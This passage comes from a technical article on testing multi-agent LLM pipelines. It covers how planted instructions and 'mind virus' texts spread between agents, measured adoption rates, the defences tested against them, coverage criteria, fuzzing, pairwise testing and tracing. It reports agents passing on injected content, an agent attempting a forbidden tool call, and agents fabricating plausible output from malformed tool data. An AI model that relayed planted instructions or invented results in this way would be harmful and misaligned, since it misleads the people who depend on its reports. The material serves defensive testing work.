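| Agent seeded by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the text in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
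| Later agent with the text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the later agents, 88 percent had the text in their standing instructions and 12 percent had it elsewhere, so the average rate after the first hop was about 50 percent. At these rates, the text would survive three hops in a single line 15 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.50 × 0.50). Using the first hop's 61 percent throughout would give 23 percent. Papadopoulos and colleagues report a small drop at the second hop and mostly constant rates after that, so a tester who measured only the first hop would miss the drop.

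The reasons for failure also changed. The seeded agent almost always tried to spread the text, and it failed when other agents declined the text. Later agents often didn't mention it. When later agents with the text in their standing instructions did try to spread it, they succeeded about 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the seeded agent. This may be because later hops include only text that at least one agent had already accepted. Testing whether a single agent accepts an instruction doesn't measure how often it will pass the instruction on.

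In another experiment, six agents worked together on code. The planted text spread well when the seeded agent could message all the others. When that agent could message only one other, which then had to get the rest to accept the text, it often failed at that second step. The researchers had developed the text for the first arrangement.

The rates also vary by model and task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even as the seeded agent, removed it from its own instructions and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When Wang varied only the task, GPT-4o mini adopted planted content in 98.9 percent of 90 runs on security analysis, 36.7 percent on information retrieval and 27.8 percent on code recommendations. The agents in a pipeline do different tasks, so their rates are likely to differ even if they all use the same model.

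The content can also change as it spreads. Some texts that promoted an ideology kept spreading at the same rate over ten hops, but the ideology faded as agents reworded the texts. Counting infected agents would therefore overstate how many still carried the original idea.

None of these percentages is an estimate for the financial pipeline. Its analyst receives one message and writes one reply, whereas the agents in *Mind Viruses* each had ten turns to persuade one another and could edit their own standing instructions.

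### What checks between agents can stop

Adding a check at every boundary in Wang's pipeline reduced the number of runs with planted content in the final output from 75 to zero. The check compared agents' outputs with reference outputs generated before Wang planted anything. Like Singh and Pawar's gates, it relied on references that a working pipeline would not have, so Wang calls the result an upper bound. Even with the references, planted content appeared at one or more stages in 60 runs. The averages imply that it appeared at more than one stage in at least seven of those runs, so the check did not always stop it at the first boundary.

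A gate without reference outputs can ask a model to check the text in a fresh session that doesn't include the planted content. Wang tried this on single agents using eight models, with 20 runs each. The check reduced the share of affected outputs by 20 to 79 percent, with a median of 36.5 percent. On GPT-4o mini, affected runs fell from 10 to 5. In a separate test, asking the same model to check itself within the original conversation made no difference (75 of 100 runs were affected either way). Wang also reports that self-checking made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, but affected runs only rose from 14 to 16 out of 20, which could easily be chance.

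Fresh checks worked better on false facts than on planted preferences. A model can check a claim about the capital of France against facts from its training, but it has no similar reference for a planted preference for one product. A gate that only looks up facts would also be weaker against planted preferences.

Paul and Nandy tested four protections separately and together. Signing each message and recording its origin reduced the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent. Filtering text at every agent's boundary reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43 to 9.5 percent. Restricting each agent's tools prevented direct use of forbidden ones, and an anomaly detector reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator from 28 to 4.5 percent. Paul and Nandy report that 4.2 percent of attacks succeeded against all four protections together, but their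 separate results for the four points of entry average 3.2 percent when weighted by the number of routes.

There are other reasons to treat these results cautiously. With 200 attempts, each success adds half a percentage point, so a rate of 2.8 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes. The boundary filter left success between agents at exactly 31 percent, although it was supposed to screen those messages too. It is unclear why signing worked so well. A signature can show that a message came from the researcher, but it would still be valid if the researcher had copied the hidden sentence from a filing. Signing should help against forged messages, and a record of origin might let a later agent see that a passage came from an outside document.

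Restricting an agent's tools helps however an instruction arrives, because an agent can't delete a database it can't access. It does little for the financial report, since the writer can play down the debts without using tools. Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging text written by agents so that later agents would not execute untrusted instructions in it. Like signing, tagging gives the receiving agent information about a message but leaves the agent to decide what to do with the content.

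The simplest protection in *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions, stopped nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested more than 150 new texts on Claude Haiku 4.5, all designed to get past the warning, and none spread beyond one hop. The warning works because these texts contain open requests to be copied. The hidden sentence about debts contains no such request, so an agent with the same warning might still pass it on as part of its normal work.

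### Following a harmless marker through the pipeline

A team can measure this kind of spread in its own pipeline without writing an attack. The tester works on a copy of the pipeline that has no access to live accounts or customer data and places a harmless instruction at one entry point. The instruction might ask for the first line of the output in capital letters and include a made-up reference number. The tester saves every agent's output and notes the last stage that repeats the instruction and the last stage that acts on it.

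The reference number makes it easy to find outputs that repeat the instruction, and the capital letters show that an agent obeyed it. These need separate checks because an agent can repeat an instruction without obeying it. An agent that reports a suspicious instruction and refuses to follow it would repeat the reference number, but its first line would not be in capitals. Keyword searches for planted false facts have a similar problem, since an agent that corrects a false claim usually repeats it. Wang found that these searches had a false-positive rate of 83 percent. The tester should also read a sample of outputs, because an agent might reword the instruction and drop the number.

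The results for the financial pipeline might look like this (the example is invented):

| Entry point | Last stage that repeats the marker | Last stage that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Researcher | Researcher |
| Company filing | Analyst | Writer |
| Message from analyst to writer | None | Writer |

The filing row shows how single-agent tests can miss the problem. The researcher and analyst repeat the marker but don't obey it, so both pass a test of whether they follow hidden instructions. The writer passes its test because the tester gives it a clean table of ratios. The failure appears only when the writer receives the researcher's and analyst's real outputs. A gate after the researcher could remove the marker, but it wouldn't catch text that enters later.

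The tester repeats the procedure at every entry point: the user's request, the filing, the output of each tool and each handoff. The tester also needs runs without the marker, since a writer may use capital letters anyway. A reviewer that returns the writer's report unchanged will keep the capitals, so the tester should count an agent as acting on the instruction only if its input contained the instruction and did not already show the effect. If agents receive the full conversation, a later agent may read the marker even after an earlier one has dropped it, so it's worth recording every stage.

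The tester calculates the rate for a handoff by dividing the number of runs in which the marker survived the handoff by the number in which the marker reached it. Suppose that in 100 runs the marker appears in 80 of the researcher's outputs, 60 of the analyst's and 12 of the writer's. In a pipeline that passes on only the latest output, the rates are 80, 75 and 20 percent. A tester who assumed 80 percent for every handoff would expect the marker in 51 of the writer's outputs instead of 12.

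Testing five entry points with 100 runs each takes 500 runs. At the earlier assumed price of $0.04 per stage, this costs about $80 if each run has four stages. If no agent acts on the marker in 100 independent runs from one entry point, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

If the pipeline keeps notes between filings, the tester should also process several clean filings after the marked one, because a check straight after the marked filing would miss a delayed effect. In Wang's tests of longer conversations, three of the twelve combinations of model and content showed no effect immediately after the planting but showed one in all five runs by turn 20. (Wang's text gives the number as four, but the counts show three.)

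The marker test shows which routes one particular text can take. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful content spread less readily than benign content, so agents may pass on a harmless marker more often than a dangerous instruction. But an attacker can revise the wording after each failure. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against leading defences. A marker that stops at the researcher is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker's text would stop there too.

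## Trials of coverage measures and automatic test generation

The marker test begins with a list of entry points. If five are listed and the tests use three, coverage is 60 percent, whether or not the tests pass. An unlisted entry point can't lower the figure. Testers often call the listed items obligations. In two recent studies, software wrote the list from a program's source code and then generated tests for the items on it.

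### Listing agents, tools and forbidden calls

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, represent a program with several agents as a graph. Its points are the agents and the tools. Its lines show which agent may use which tool, which agent must not use which tool, and which agent may pass control to another. Full coverage has four criteria:

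- Tests reach every agent that the program can reach.
- Every agent uses each tool it may use.
- For every forbidden pairing of agent and tool, a test produces explicit evidence of the restriction, such as a blocked call or a refusal.
- Control passes along every declared route between agents.

The main example is an airline's customer-service program from the samples for OpenAI's Agents SDK. A triage agent sends each customer either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats, and both can send the customer back. The question-answering agent has a lookup tool, the seat agent has a tool for updating seats, and the triage agent has no tools. The list therefore contains 13 obligations, made up of 3 agents, 2 allowed tool uses, 4 forbidden tool uses and 4 routes between agents.

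Forbidden uses need deliberate tests. If the triage agent never tries to change a seat, that may be because no customer asked it to. A test has to include a request that could prompt the forbidden use, such as one from a customer who wants a window seat at once.

Forbidden uses also soon make up most of the list. If each of n agents has one tool of its own, each agent must not use the other n − 1 tools, which gives n(n − 1) forbidden pairs. Three of the ten programs in the study have this pattern. The one with 4 agents has 12 forbidden pairs, the one with 7 has 42, and the one with 12 has 132. In a fixed pipeline with one tool per agent, the n agents, n allowed uses and n − 1 routes bring the total to n² + 2n − 1 obligations. Six agents would give 47, of which 30 are forbidden uses.

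### What the generated tests reached

Ordinary code turns each obligation into a goal, and GPT-4.1 mini writes a customer request meant to achieve it without naming the tool or agent. The test program runs the request and checks the trace for the expected event. If the event is missing, the program shows the model what happened and the model tries again, up to five attempts in total.

In one case, a general assistant was supposed to pass users who preferred Spanish to a Spanish-speaking assistant. It answered the first three requests itself and passed the user on only after the fourth, which said that the user would be happy to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish. The coverage report counts this route as exercised, just as it would have if the first request had worked. A developer who reads the traces would learn, more usefully, that the assistant often keeps users it should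 pass on.

| Obligation | Listed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool uses | 65 | 45 (69.2%) |
| Routes between agents | 41 | 31 (75.6%) |
| Forbidden tool calls that a test provoked | 248 | 23 (9.3%) |

The abstract gives different figures for the first two rows, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. The table's totals are probably right, because with the 248 forbidden uses and 49 agents they add up to the 403 obligations that the paper reports throughout. With the abstract's totals, the sum would be 420.

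The tests took 39,216 seconds, or nearly 11 hours, and 3,637 calls to the model that wrote the requests. The program with 12 agents accounted for about half the time and 63 percent of the calls. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, so the percentages could change if the evaluations were repeated.

Some of the gaps came from the list or the test program. The tests missed 20 allowed uses, 11 of them in a single investment program, where many of the listed "tools" were ways of passing control to another agent and the test program couldn't call them as tools. Most of the other misses involved agents two steps from the start or agents whose jobs overlapped. Distance from the start matters much less in a fixed pipeline, because every completed run reaches every agent.

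The count of forbidden calls is harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, a refusal is enough to cover a forbidden pair, but the experiment counted a pair only if the agent attempted the call. A score of zero could therefore mean either that the agents always followed the rules or that the tests never gave them a reason to break the rules. In the airline program, requests about seats went to the seat agent, which was allowed to change seats, so the question-answering agent may never have had a reason to attempt a change.

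The airline program's reported score of 0 out of 4 also leaves out a violation. In a test designed to make the seat agent use the lookup tool, the triage agent tried to use it instead, which the rules also forbid. This call wasn't counted because the test targeted the seat agent. The true number of forbidden pairs that agents attempted may therefore be higher than 23.

On the other hand, some of the 23 might be impossible in normal use, because the test program supplied dummy versions of the forbidden tools, which recorded and refused each call. An agent can't call a tool that the finished program never offers it. Leaving the tool out is the most reliable way to enforce such a restriction, and testing that only requires checking the configuration.

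A final experiment shows that structural tests check little of what an agent writes. The researchers made the airline's tools return malformed data. The agents sometimes invented plausible content from it and still passed, because the test checked only that the agent called the tool, that the run didn't crash and that the reply hid the raw error. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge this limit and leave to later work whether test suites with higher structural coverage find more faults.

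### Tests and verdicts from a model-written specification

Hui and colleagues' tool, FLARE, also checks whether each run was correct. It is a fuzzer, a program that runs software many times with automatically varied settings or inputs to look for failures. It works in three phases.

First, one model reads the source code and writes a specification covering the order of agents, the stopping conditions, and each agent's task and use of tools. Another model lists the behaviours that tests should exercise. For each agent, these include its normal tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: producing nothing for three turns, looping after the work is finished, and straying outside its role. For the whole program, the model lists every order in which the agents are allowed to run.

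FLARE then runs the program repeatedly, starting from task descriptions that a model has written. Between runs, it may change one agent's temperature or model, or change which agent goes first if the program doesn't fix the order. If a change raises coverage, FLARE makes similar changes more often. It never changes the user's request after the start, because a new request could require a new specification.

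Finally, a model compares the logs with the specification and reports violations, and a second model reviews each report.

This can find faults like the one in ShortsMaker, a video-making program. Its director agent is supposed to make the video and then end the run. But the settings don't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director can't end the run after finishing the video, and the agents keep looping. Each agent's instructions look reasonable on their own, but the fault lies in how they combine with the settings, and a developer's one or two test cases could easily miss it.

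Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 AutoGen applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. FLARE covered 96.9 percent of the orders in which agents are allowed to run, compared with 87.4 percent for the best of three existing fuzzers. It covered 91.1 percent of the behaviours of individual agents according to the abstract, and 91.4 percent according to the results table. The best alternative covered 90.1 percent, a difference too small to matter.

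The second measure couldn't have separated good tests from poor ones in these applications. FLARE and one of the older fuzzers both covered 100 percent of the listed behaviours in all 16, excluding the three kinds of misbehaviour. Those three, like forbidden calls, can be covered only if the software goes wrong. An application whose agents always behave properly therefore can't reach 100 percent on the full list, so full coverage isn't a desirable goal.

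FLARE reported 56 failures in how agents worked, plus 5 crashes, for a total of 61:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| An agent did its task wrongly or not at all | 25 |
| Misused, omitted or failed tool calls | 16 |
| The run stopped too early or failed to stop | 11 |
| Agents ran in the wrong order | 4 |
| Crash | 5 |

The paper's introduction describes 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems and 5 crashes, but the detailed results support 56 such failures and 5 crashes. In one of the 56, an agent that was supposed to analyse property listings in Rome processed listings for Milan instead.

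The older fuzzers each found between two and six crashes but missed all the other failures because they had no way to recognise them. Hui and colleagues didn't run FLARE's judging models on the logs from those fuzzers. The comparison therefore shows the value of an oracle for failures other than crashes, but not that choosing tests by coverage finds more failures than choosing them another way.

### When models write the list and mark the answers

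Models write FLARE's specifications, list the behaviours, decide which ones a run exercised and judge the result. An error at any of these steps changes the figures. Three of the researchers checked the specifications and agreed with 61 of 64 parts, which is good evidence that the specifications are accurate. They report no similar check of the 56 failures, so the number of false alarms among them is unknown.

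Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as FLARE's model raised the number of reported failures from 56 to 67 on the same 16 applications. Coverage of agent orders fell from 96.9 to 90.6 percent, and coverage of individual behaviours from 91.4 to 81.6 percent. Gemini may have detected real failures that GPT-4.1 missed, as Hui and colleagues suggest, or it may have raised more false alarms. In either case, a team can't compare its coverage from month to month if the model used to measure it has changed.

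The results for one application, Game Creator, suggest that the models' outputs can conflict. It reached 100 percent coverage with the misbehaviours included, which should mean that its agents had gone wrong in the listed ways, but the judging models reported no failures. Either the coverage model reported misbehaviour that hadn't happened or the judging models failed to detect real misbehaviour.

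The larger concern for the financial pipeline is that FLARE shortens the logs before the judging models read them, keeping only the first, middle and last sentences of each message. These are often enough to show that an agent refused a task or worked on the wrong city. But FLARE would usually cut a false revenue figure in the fourth line of a table before any model could check it.

The specification also comes from the program's own instructions. If a developer tells the analyst to divide debt by revenue when the firm wanted debt divided by equity, the specification will require the wrong ratio. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that wrote tests after seeing faulty code. A team can reduce this risk by comparing the specification with a description of the task written by someone who hasn't seen the prompts.

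Finally, some failures may occur only in the altered program. A pipeline that works with its usual model at temperature zero may fail with a different model at temperature one. Such a failure is useful to know about before changing models, but the developer should repeat the failing run with the normal settings before treating it as a current fault.

### One legal order, many possible messages

The number of legal orders depends on how the program chooses the next agent. There are two if ShortsMaker's voice actor and graphic designer can work in either order. If the program fixes the order, there is only one, so the first completed run brings this kind of coverage to 100 percent.

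The same is true of the financial pipeline, even if that one run used a clean filing and left almost all possible message content untested. Testers can learn a lot from path coverage when agents choose the route, but when the sequence is fixed they learn little more than that the program runs.

There may still be several paths inside a stage. Bhardwaj counts each sequence of actions and tool calls as a path, so a researcher agent that can search, open and reread documents has many. Because nobody knows the total, Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

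estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂),

where d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the tests show 10 paths, 4 of them once and 2 of them twice, the estimate is 10 + 16/4 = 14 and coverage is 71 percent. If the next run shows a new path, the estimate rises to 17.25 and coverage falls to 64 percent. The fall is reasonable, since new paths are a sign that more remain, but a team that requires coverage to rise with every release would find it confusing.

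Bhardwaj also measures the share of tools that the tests used and points out that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. A separate measure shows whether tests called each tool with extreme values, such as a zero or an empty list. This comes closer to testing content, but it covers only the values agents send to tools, not the prose they send each other.

There is little evidence so far that any of these figures predicts how many faults a test suite will find. Konstantinou and colleagues found no consistent link between the share of code that tests executed and the faults they detected. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, cites a similar result for neural networks, where activating more of a network's units didn't reliably reveal more defects. The study judges test suites by the failures they expose on requests that the system otherwise handles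 correctly.

A team can apply a comparable check to its own tests with mutation testing, which damages the pipeline on purpose to see whether the tests detect it. Unlike most fault injection, mutation testing changes the pipeline's own definition. Bhardwaj lists twelve kinds of damage, including deleting an instruction from a prompt, removing a tool, replacing the model and cutting off part of the input. Because agents vary from run to run, one different answer isn't enough to show detection, so the tester has to compare pass rates, or other features of the runs, before and after the damage. Applying all twelve kinds to each of six agents, with 100 runs each at the earlier price of $0.24 per run, would cost about $1,730 for one test scenario. A team could start with deleted instructions, which are easy to produce and resemble mistakes developers make.

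### Covering every pair of conditions

To cover what the messages contain, the tester needs a list of possible conditions. The earlier calculation used five for each of six stages (correct, incomplete, wrong, malformed, or carrying a planted instruction), which gave 15,625 combinations. Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests because it requires only that, for any two stages, every combination of their conditions appears in at least one test.

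There are 15 ways to choose two stages from six, and each has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of conditions, so the list has 375 pairs. One test covers 15 of them. At least 25 tests are therefore necessary, and 25 are enough. To construct them, number the conditions from 0 to 4 and let a and b each take every value from 0 to 4. Each of the 25 choices gives one test:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
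| Condition | a | b | a + b | a + 2b | a + 3b | a + 4b |

A result of 5 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. With a = 3 and b = 2, the conditions are 3, 2, 0, 2, 4 and 1. The first stage gets a malformed input, the second a wrong one, the third a correct one, the fourth a wrong one, the fifth a planted instruction and the sixth an incomplete input. The method works because the conditions at any two stages determine a and b. No two tests can therefore have the same pair of conditions at the same two stages, so the 25 tests cover all 25 possible pairs at those stages.

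The coverage of a fixed six-stage pipeline depends on which list the tester uses:

| What the list contains | Items | Covered by one clean run | Covered by the 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orders of agents | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Each condition at each stage | 30 | 20% | 100% |
| Pairs of conditions | 375 | 4% | 100% |
| Sets of three conditions | 2,500 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Combinations at all six stages | 15,625 | 0.006% | 0.16% |

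If every run reaches the last stage, running each of the 25 tests once would cost $6, at $0.24 per run, and running each 299 times to rule out a 1 percent failure rate would cost about $1,800. Running every combination 299 times would cost $1.12 million.

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that requires three conditions together. Suppose the report goes wrong only when the filing is incomplete, the researcher's notes contain a wrong figure and the writer's draft carries a planted instruction. The 25 tests include only one in five such combinations of three. *TestifAI* (2026), a study of tests for deep-learning systems, explains that a pairwise set leaves the conditions outside each pair unconstrained. Testers of conventional software often stop at pairs because many faults there require only one or two conditions. Whether this holds for agents that read free text is an open question.

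The tests can also miss differences within a condition, because each test uses only one example of a "wrong" input. *M³-Test* points out that the guarantee depends on how the tester divides up the conditions.

In this arrangement, one of the 25 tests has correct inputs at every stage, and each of the other 24 has faults at exactly five stages. If the pipeline stops at a malformed file in stage one, the later conditions never have an effect, but a tester could mistakenly count them as covered. If it continues and produces a bad report, five faults could be responsible. Adding 24 tests with only one fault each avoids both problems and brings the total to 49 tests, which cost about $12 to run once each.

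Some combinations may also be impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, two of which break the rules of the system under test. The same study discusses how to order the tests when a team can run only some of them. Programs such as ACTS and PICT can generate covering sets for conventional software.

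A tester could check whether pairs are enough for a particular pipeline by running all 125 combinations for three neighbouring stages, which costs $15 at $0.04 per stage, and counting the failures that a pairwise set of 25 would have missed. The tester would need to repeat the runs to separate missed combinations from ordinary variation.

### Putting conditions in the middle of the pipeline

The tester has to inject five of the six conditions at the handoffs, because the right combination almost never occurs naturally. If each fault occurs independently in one run in 50, four specific faults occur together in about one run in six million.

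When a test injects errors at two stages, the second injection can erase the first. Suppose a test calls for a wrong figure at stage two and a malformed table at stage four. If the tester replaces the whole message at stage four with a prepared malformed table, the wrong figure disappears. In a pipeline that passes on only the latest message, the final report then depends on the prepared table alone, so the test would count towards pairwise coverage without testing the pair. It is better to damage the real message, for example by removing the column headings, and then check that the wrong figure is still there.

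A similar problem arises when a "correct" input has to follow a "wrong" one. The tester has to repair the message, as a working gate would. This test is useful, but the tester should describe it as a repair, because an agent that received wrong figures wouldn't normally produce correct ones.

Replacing whole messages is better when the aim is to reach one particular branch. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that supply a prepared model reply to force a chosen behaviour, then switch back to the real agent. In the financial pipeline, a tester could supply a reviewer's reply that rejects the report, then check whether the real writer can handle it. The test wouldn't show how often the real reviewer rejects a bad report.

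### Choosing tests by severity of harm

Pairwise selection gives a misplaced comma and a hidden debt the same weight if both count as "wrong", but a team with a limited budget would want more tests for the debt. In *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, Zhou (2026) suggests starting from six kinds of risk: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy or security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse by attackers. Each kind gets its own tests, such as questions with known answers for factual errors and hostile prompts for misuse. (This is not the Zhou whose team broke messages between agents.)

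One way to set priorities is to multiply the chance of a failure by the harm it would cause. To take invented numbers, if a formatting error affects one report in 50 and costs $10 to fix, its expected cost is $0.20 per report. If a planted instruction that hides a company's debts affects one report in 100,000 and costs a client $1 million, its expected cost is $10 per report, so it deserves more attention although it is 2,000 times rarer. A real team would have trouble estimating the second probability. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, the expected cost would be $0.10 and the formatting error would come first.

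For this reason, it makes sense to give the most serious harms a minimum number of tests, whatever their estimated probability. The tester of the financial pipeline might add tests that plant an instruction at every entry point and tests that use several kinds of false debt figure. Some of these could combine sets of three conditions that the pairwise tests leave out.

The evidence for this approach is weaker than its popularity in other regulated industries might suggest. Zhou illustrates the framework with an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, but doesn't compare the framework with another way of choosing tests. The approach is still easier to defend than equal weighting, because a team that can run only 50 tests has to leave something out.

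### Choosing tests by what changed

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends retesting after a new prompt, model or tool, or an update to the knowledge base. The team can often save money by retesting only part of the pipeline. If the agents run in a fixed sequence without shared notes, a change to the fifth agent can't affect the first four. The tester can then replay the first four agents' recorded messages and run only the last two agents, which costs $0.08 per run instead of $0.24.

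*Chronicle* (2026) turns this idea into a tool. It records a failed run and later lets a developer run new code at chosen points while the recording supplies everything else. It also checks that the new code calls each recorded step the expected number of times. On six recorded failures, the resulting tests detected every version that lacked a fix and accepted the fixes and some harmless edits. Replaying a complete recording gave the same result in all 20 repetitions without calling a model. The six cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would miss a failure.

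Recordings also go out of date. If the researcher gets a new model, its old notes no longer represent what the analyst will receive, and the tester has to run the pipeline from the researcher onwards. A single recording also shows only one of the messages the researcher might have written, so several recordings of the same filing make a better test.

When a change affects the whole system, the team has to decide which tests to run first. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a coding agent and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It divided the tasks into 52 or 60 groups, based on whether the old version of the agent had solved them and how it had worked. After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each group, looks for differences in the agent's behaviour and success, and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have become worse at them.

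Their data show why an average is not enough:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different family of model | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The second prompt change raised the overall success rate by 24.6 percentage points, but results got worse in a fifth of the groups, which a team looking only at the total would have missed. Some of these losses may be due to chance. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse after any rise in its failure rate, so one more failed task could be enough. They had also built the groups so that the old version solved nearly all or nearly none of the tasks in each. If a few results changed at random, the groups with nearly all successes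 would tend to look worse and the others better.

CASPER's ranking found the worsened groups earlier than a random order did. On a measure that averages the share of worsened groups found as the tester works down the list, it scored between 7.7 and 49.5 percent higher, depending on the change and the number of sample tasks. But a random order is easy to beat, because a group in which the old version failed every task can't become worse, so putting such groups last would also help. Muse and colleagues didn't test this simpler rule.

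The sample runs also use up part of the saving. Running four tasks from each of 52 groups takes 208 runs, 42 percent of the full set, before the ranking is ready. Running one task from each group takes about 10 percent, but the ranking then improved on a random order by only 7.7 to 34 percent.

In a pipeline, the developer can also use the order of the agents to decide which tests to run first. After a change to the analyst's prompt, the developer would start with tests that give the analyst difficult input, such as mixed currencies or missing years, and then run those that check how the writer uses the analyst's new output. A few complete runs are still necessary because the new output may be longer or arranged differently, and an unchanged later agent may handle it badly.

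## Records of failed runs and the search for the responsible step

When a test fails, the developer still has to find out which agent to change. If the report on a filing gives the wrong growth rate, the error could have entered at any of four stages, and the final text rarely shows which. The failure is often hard to reproduce, too. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 27 of the 128 unsolved issues in its study of open-source projects involved difficulty reproducing the problem. A developer who can't reproduce a failure has to work from the trace.

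### What a trace has to hold

Many logs contain only what each agent wrote. Suppose the researcher's table gives revenue for both years, but the software that assembles the analyst's prompt cuts off the second column. The analyst then replies that it can't compute the change in revenue. In a log of outputs, the analyst appears to have ignored half the table. Only a record of the exact text it received would show that the software was at fault.

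Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, analysed 184 published logs that lacked these inputs. They concluded that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21 percent of them. To collect fuller traces, they placed a small program between the agents and the model service to copy every request and reply. This required no changes to the agents' code.

| What to record | What it can settle in the financial pipeline |
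|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, step and message | Which filing and which attempt a text belongs to |
| The exact input to each agent | Whether the analyst received both years |
| Each agent's output | Whether the analyst wrote 1.4 percent or the writer changed it |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and status | Whether the download failed or returned last year's filing |
| Model, settings and prompt versions | Whether the researcher's prompt changed after the last good run |
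| Links from each message to those it drew on | Which revenue figure lies behind the 1.4 percent |

The links are the hardest part to record. Software can log that the writer ran after the analyst, but it can't detect that "1.4 percent" depends on the researcher's $421 million. The developer can require each agent to cite the message each figure came from, although an agent may cite the wrong one.

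The status of each call also matters because, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), failed runs often finish without an error signal. Models acting as judges had trouble recognising timeouts and exceptions when they received only the final response and the correct answer.

### A shared format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span, which has a name and labelled details. Identifiers passed with each call link the spans of one run into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating or invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. In a pipeline, one workflow span could contain an agent span for each stage, which would in turn contain that agent's model and tool calls.

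These conventions, like the ones for model calls, still have the status "Development", so field names can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry also tells existing recording libraries to keep their older version as the default and let users opt in to the newest one. Two agents built with different libraries may therefore record the same detail under different names, and a search for one name would miss part of the pipeline. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace helps.

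Seyedghorban and colleagues built their tool, llmmas-otel, on OpenTelemetry and gave the handoff its own spans, one for sending and one for receiving. Each span records the sender, the receiver, a message identifier, a short preview and a hash, which is a fixed-length code computed from the text. If the hashes match, the analyst almost certainly received exactly what the researcher sent. The developer marks the start of the task, its phases and agent steps in the pipeline's code, along with the messages, tool calls and model calls to record. The tool then creates the spans, links them and exports the trace.

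The same tool can inject 14 faults, such as dropping a message or returning a malformed model reply. It records each fault on the affected span, so faulted and normal runs have the same layout. The tester can then line up the two runs and look for the first step where they differ. Two normal runs will also differ somewhere, so the tester needs several runs of each kind.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays, on 30 programming tasks with five runs per condition. In a demonstration with two agents, delaying the handoff by one second lengthened the run by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, delaying a model call by one second lengthened the run by an average of 48.1 seconds and a median of 13.9 seconds. Delaying a handoff caused a larger average increase but a smaller median increase, so these results don't show whether ChatDev is more sensitive to delayed model calls or delayed handoffs.

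### Storage and private data

Storing the text costs little compared with running the pipeline. At about four bytes per token, the 24,000 tokens that the four-stage pipeline reads and writes in a run take up 96 kilobytes. A million runs would take up 96 gigabytes, while the runs themselves would cost $160,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If every agent receives the full conversation, a log that copies each input stores the first message several times. The team can instead store each message once and refer to it by its identifier, as long as the log also records anything the software cut from or added to each agent's input.

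Private data are a harder problem. A company filing is public, but a pipeline handling customers' emails may copy names and account numbers into every agent's input. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, explains that the conventions leave out prompts and replies by default because these often contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes an optional event that can store them separately from the trace. A team could then keep the trace for a year, limit who can read the messages and delete them after a month. A team that never turns the option on may know how long each agent took in a failed run but be unable to see that 412 became 421.

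Hashes offer only partial protection, because someone can recover text as short as a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches. Hashes also can't show what changed in a message. Chen and colleagues avoided most private data by using public test questions and a browser with no personal profile. They also filtered out file paths and possible identifiers, then inspected each trace by hand. A company studying failures on its customers' real requests can filter and inspect traces too, but it can't start with data that is mostly free of private information.

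### What the MAST study found in its traces

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the most widely used list of failures drawn from such records. Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed its categories while reading traces instead of fixing them in advance. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and agreed closely.

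Published trace counts differ because the dataset grew and people read only part of it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the 14 failure modes come from 150 traces. A model then applied the list to many more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives a total of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* offers a version with 1,242 traces labelled by OpenAI's o1, from frameworks that include ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent.

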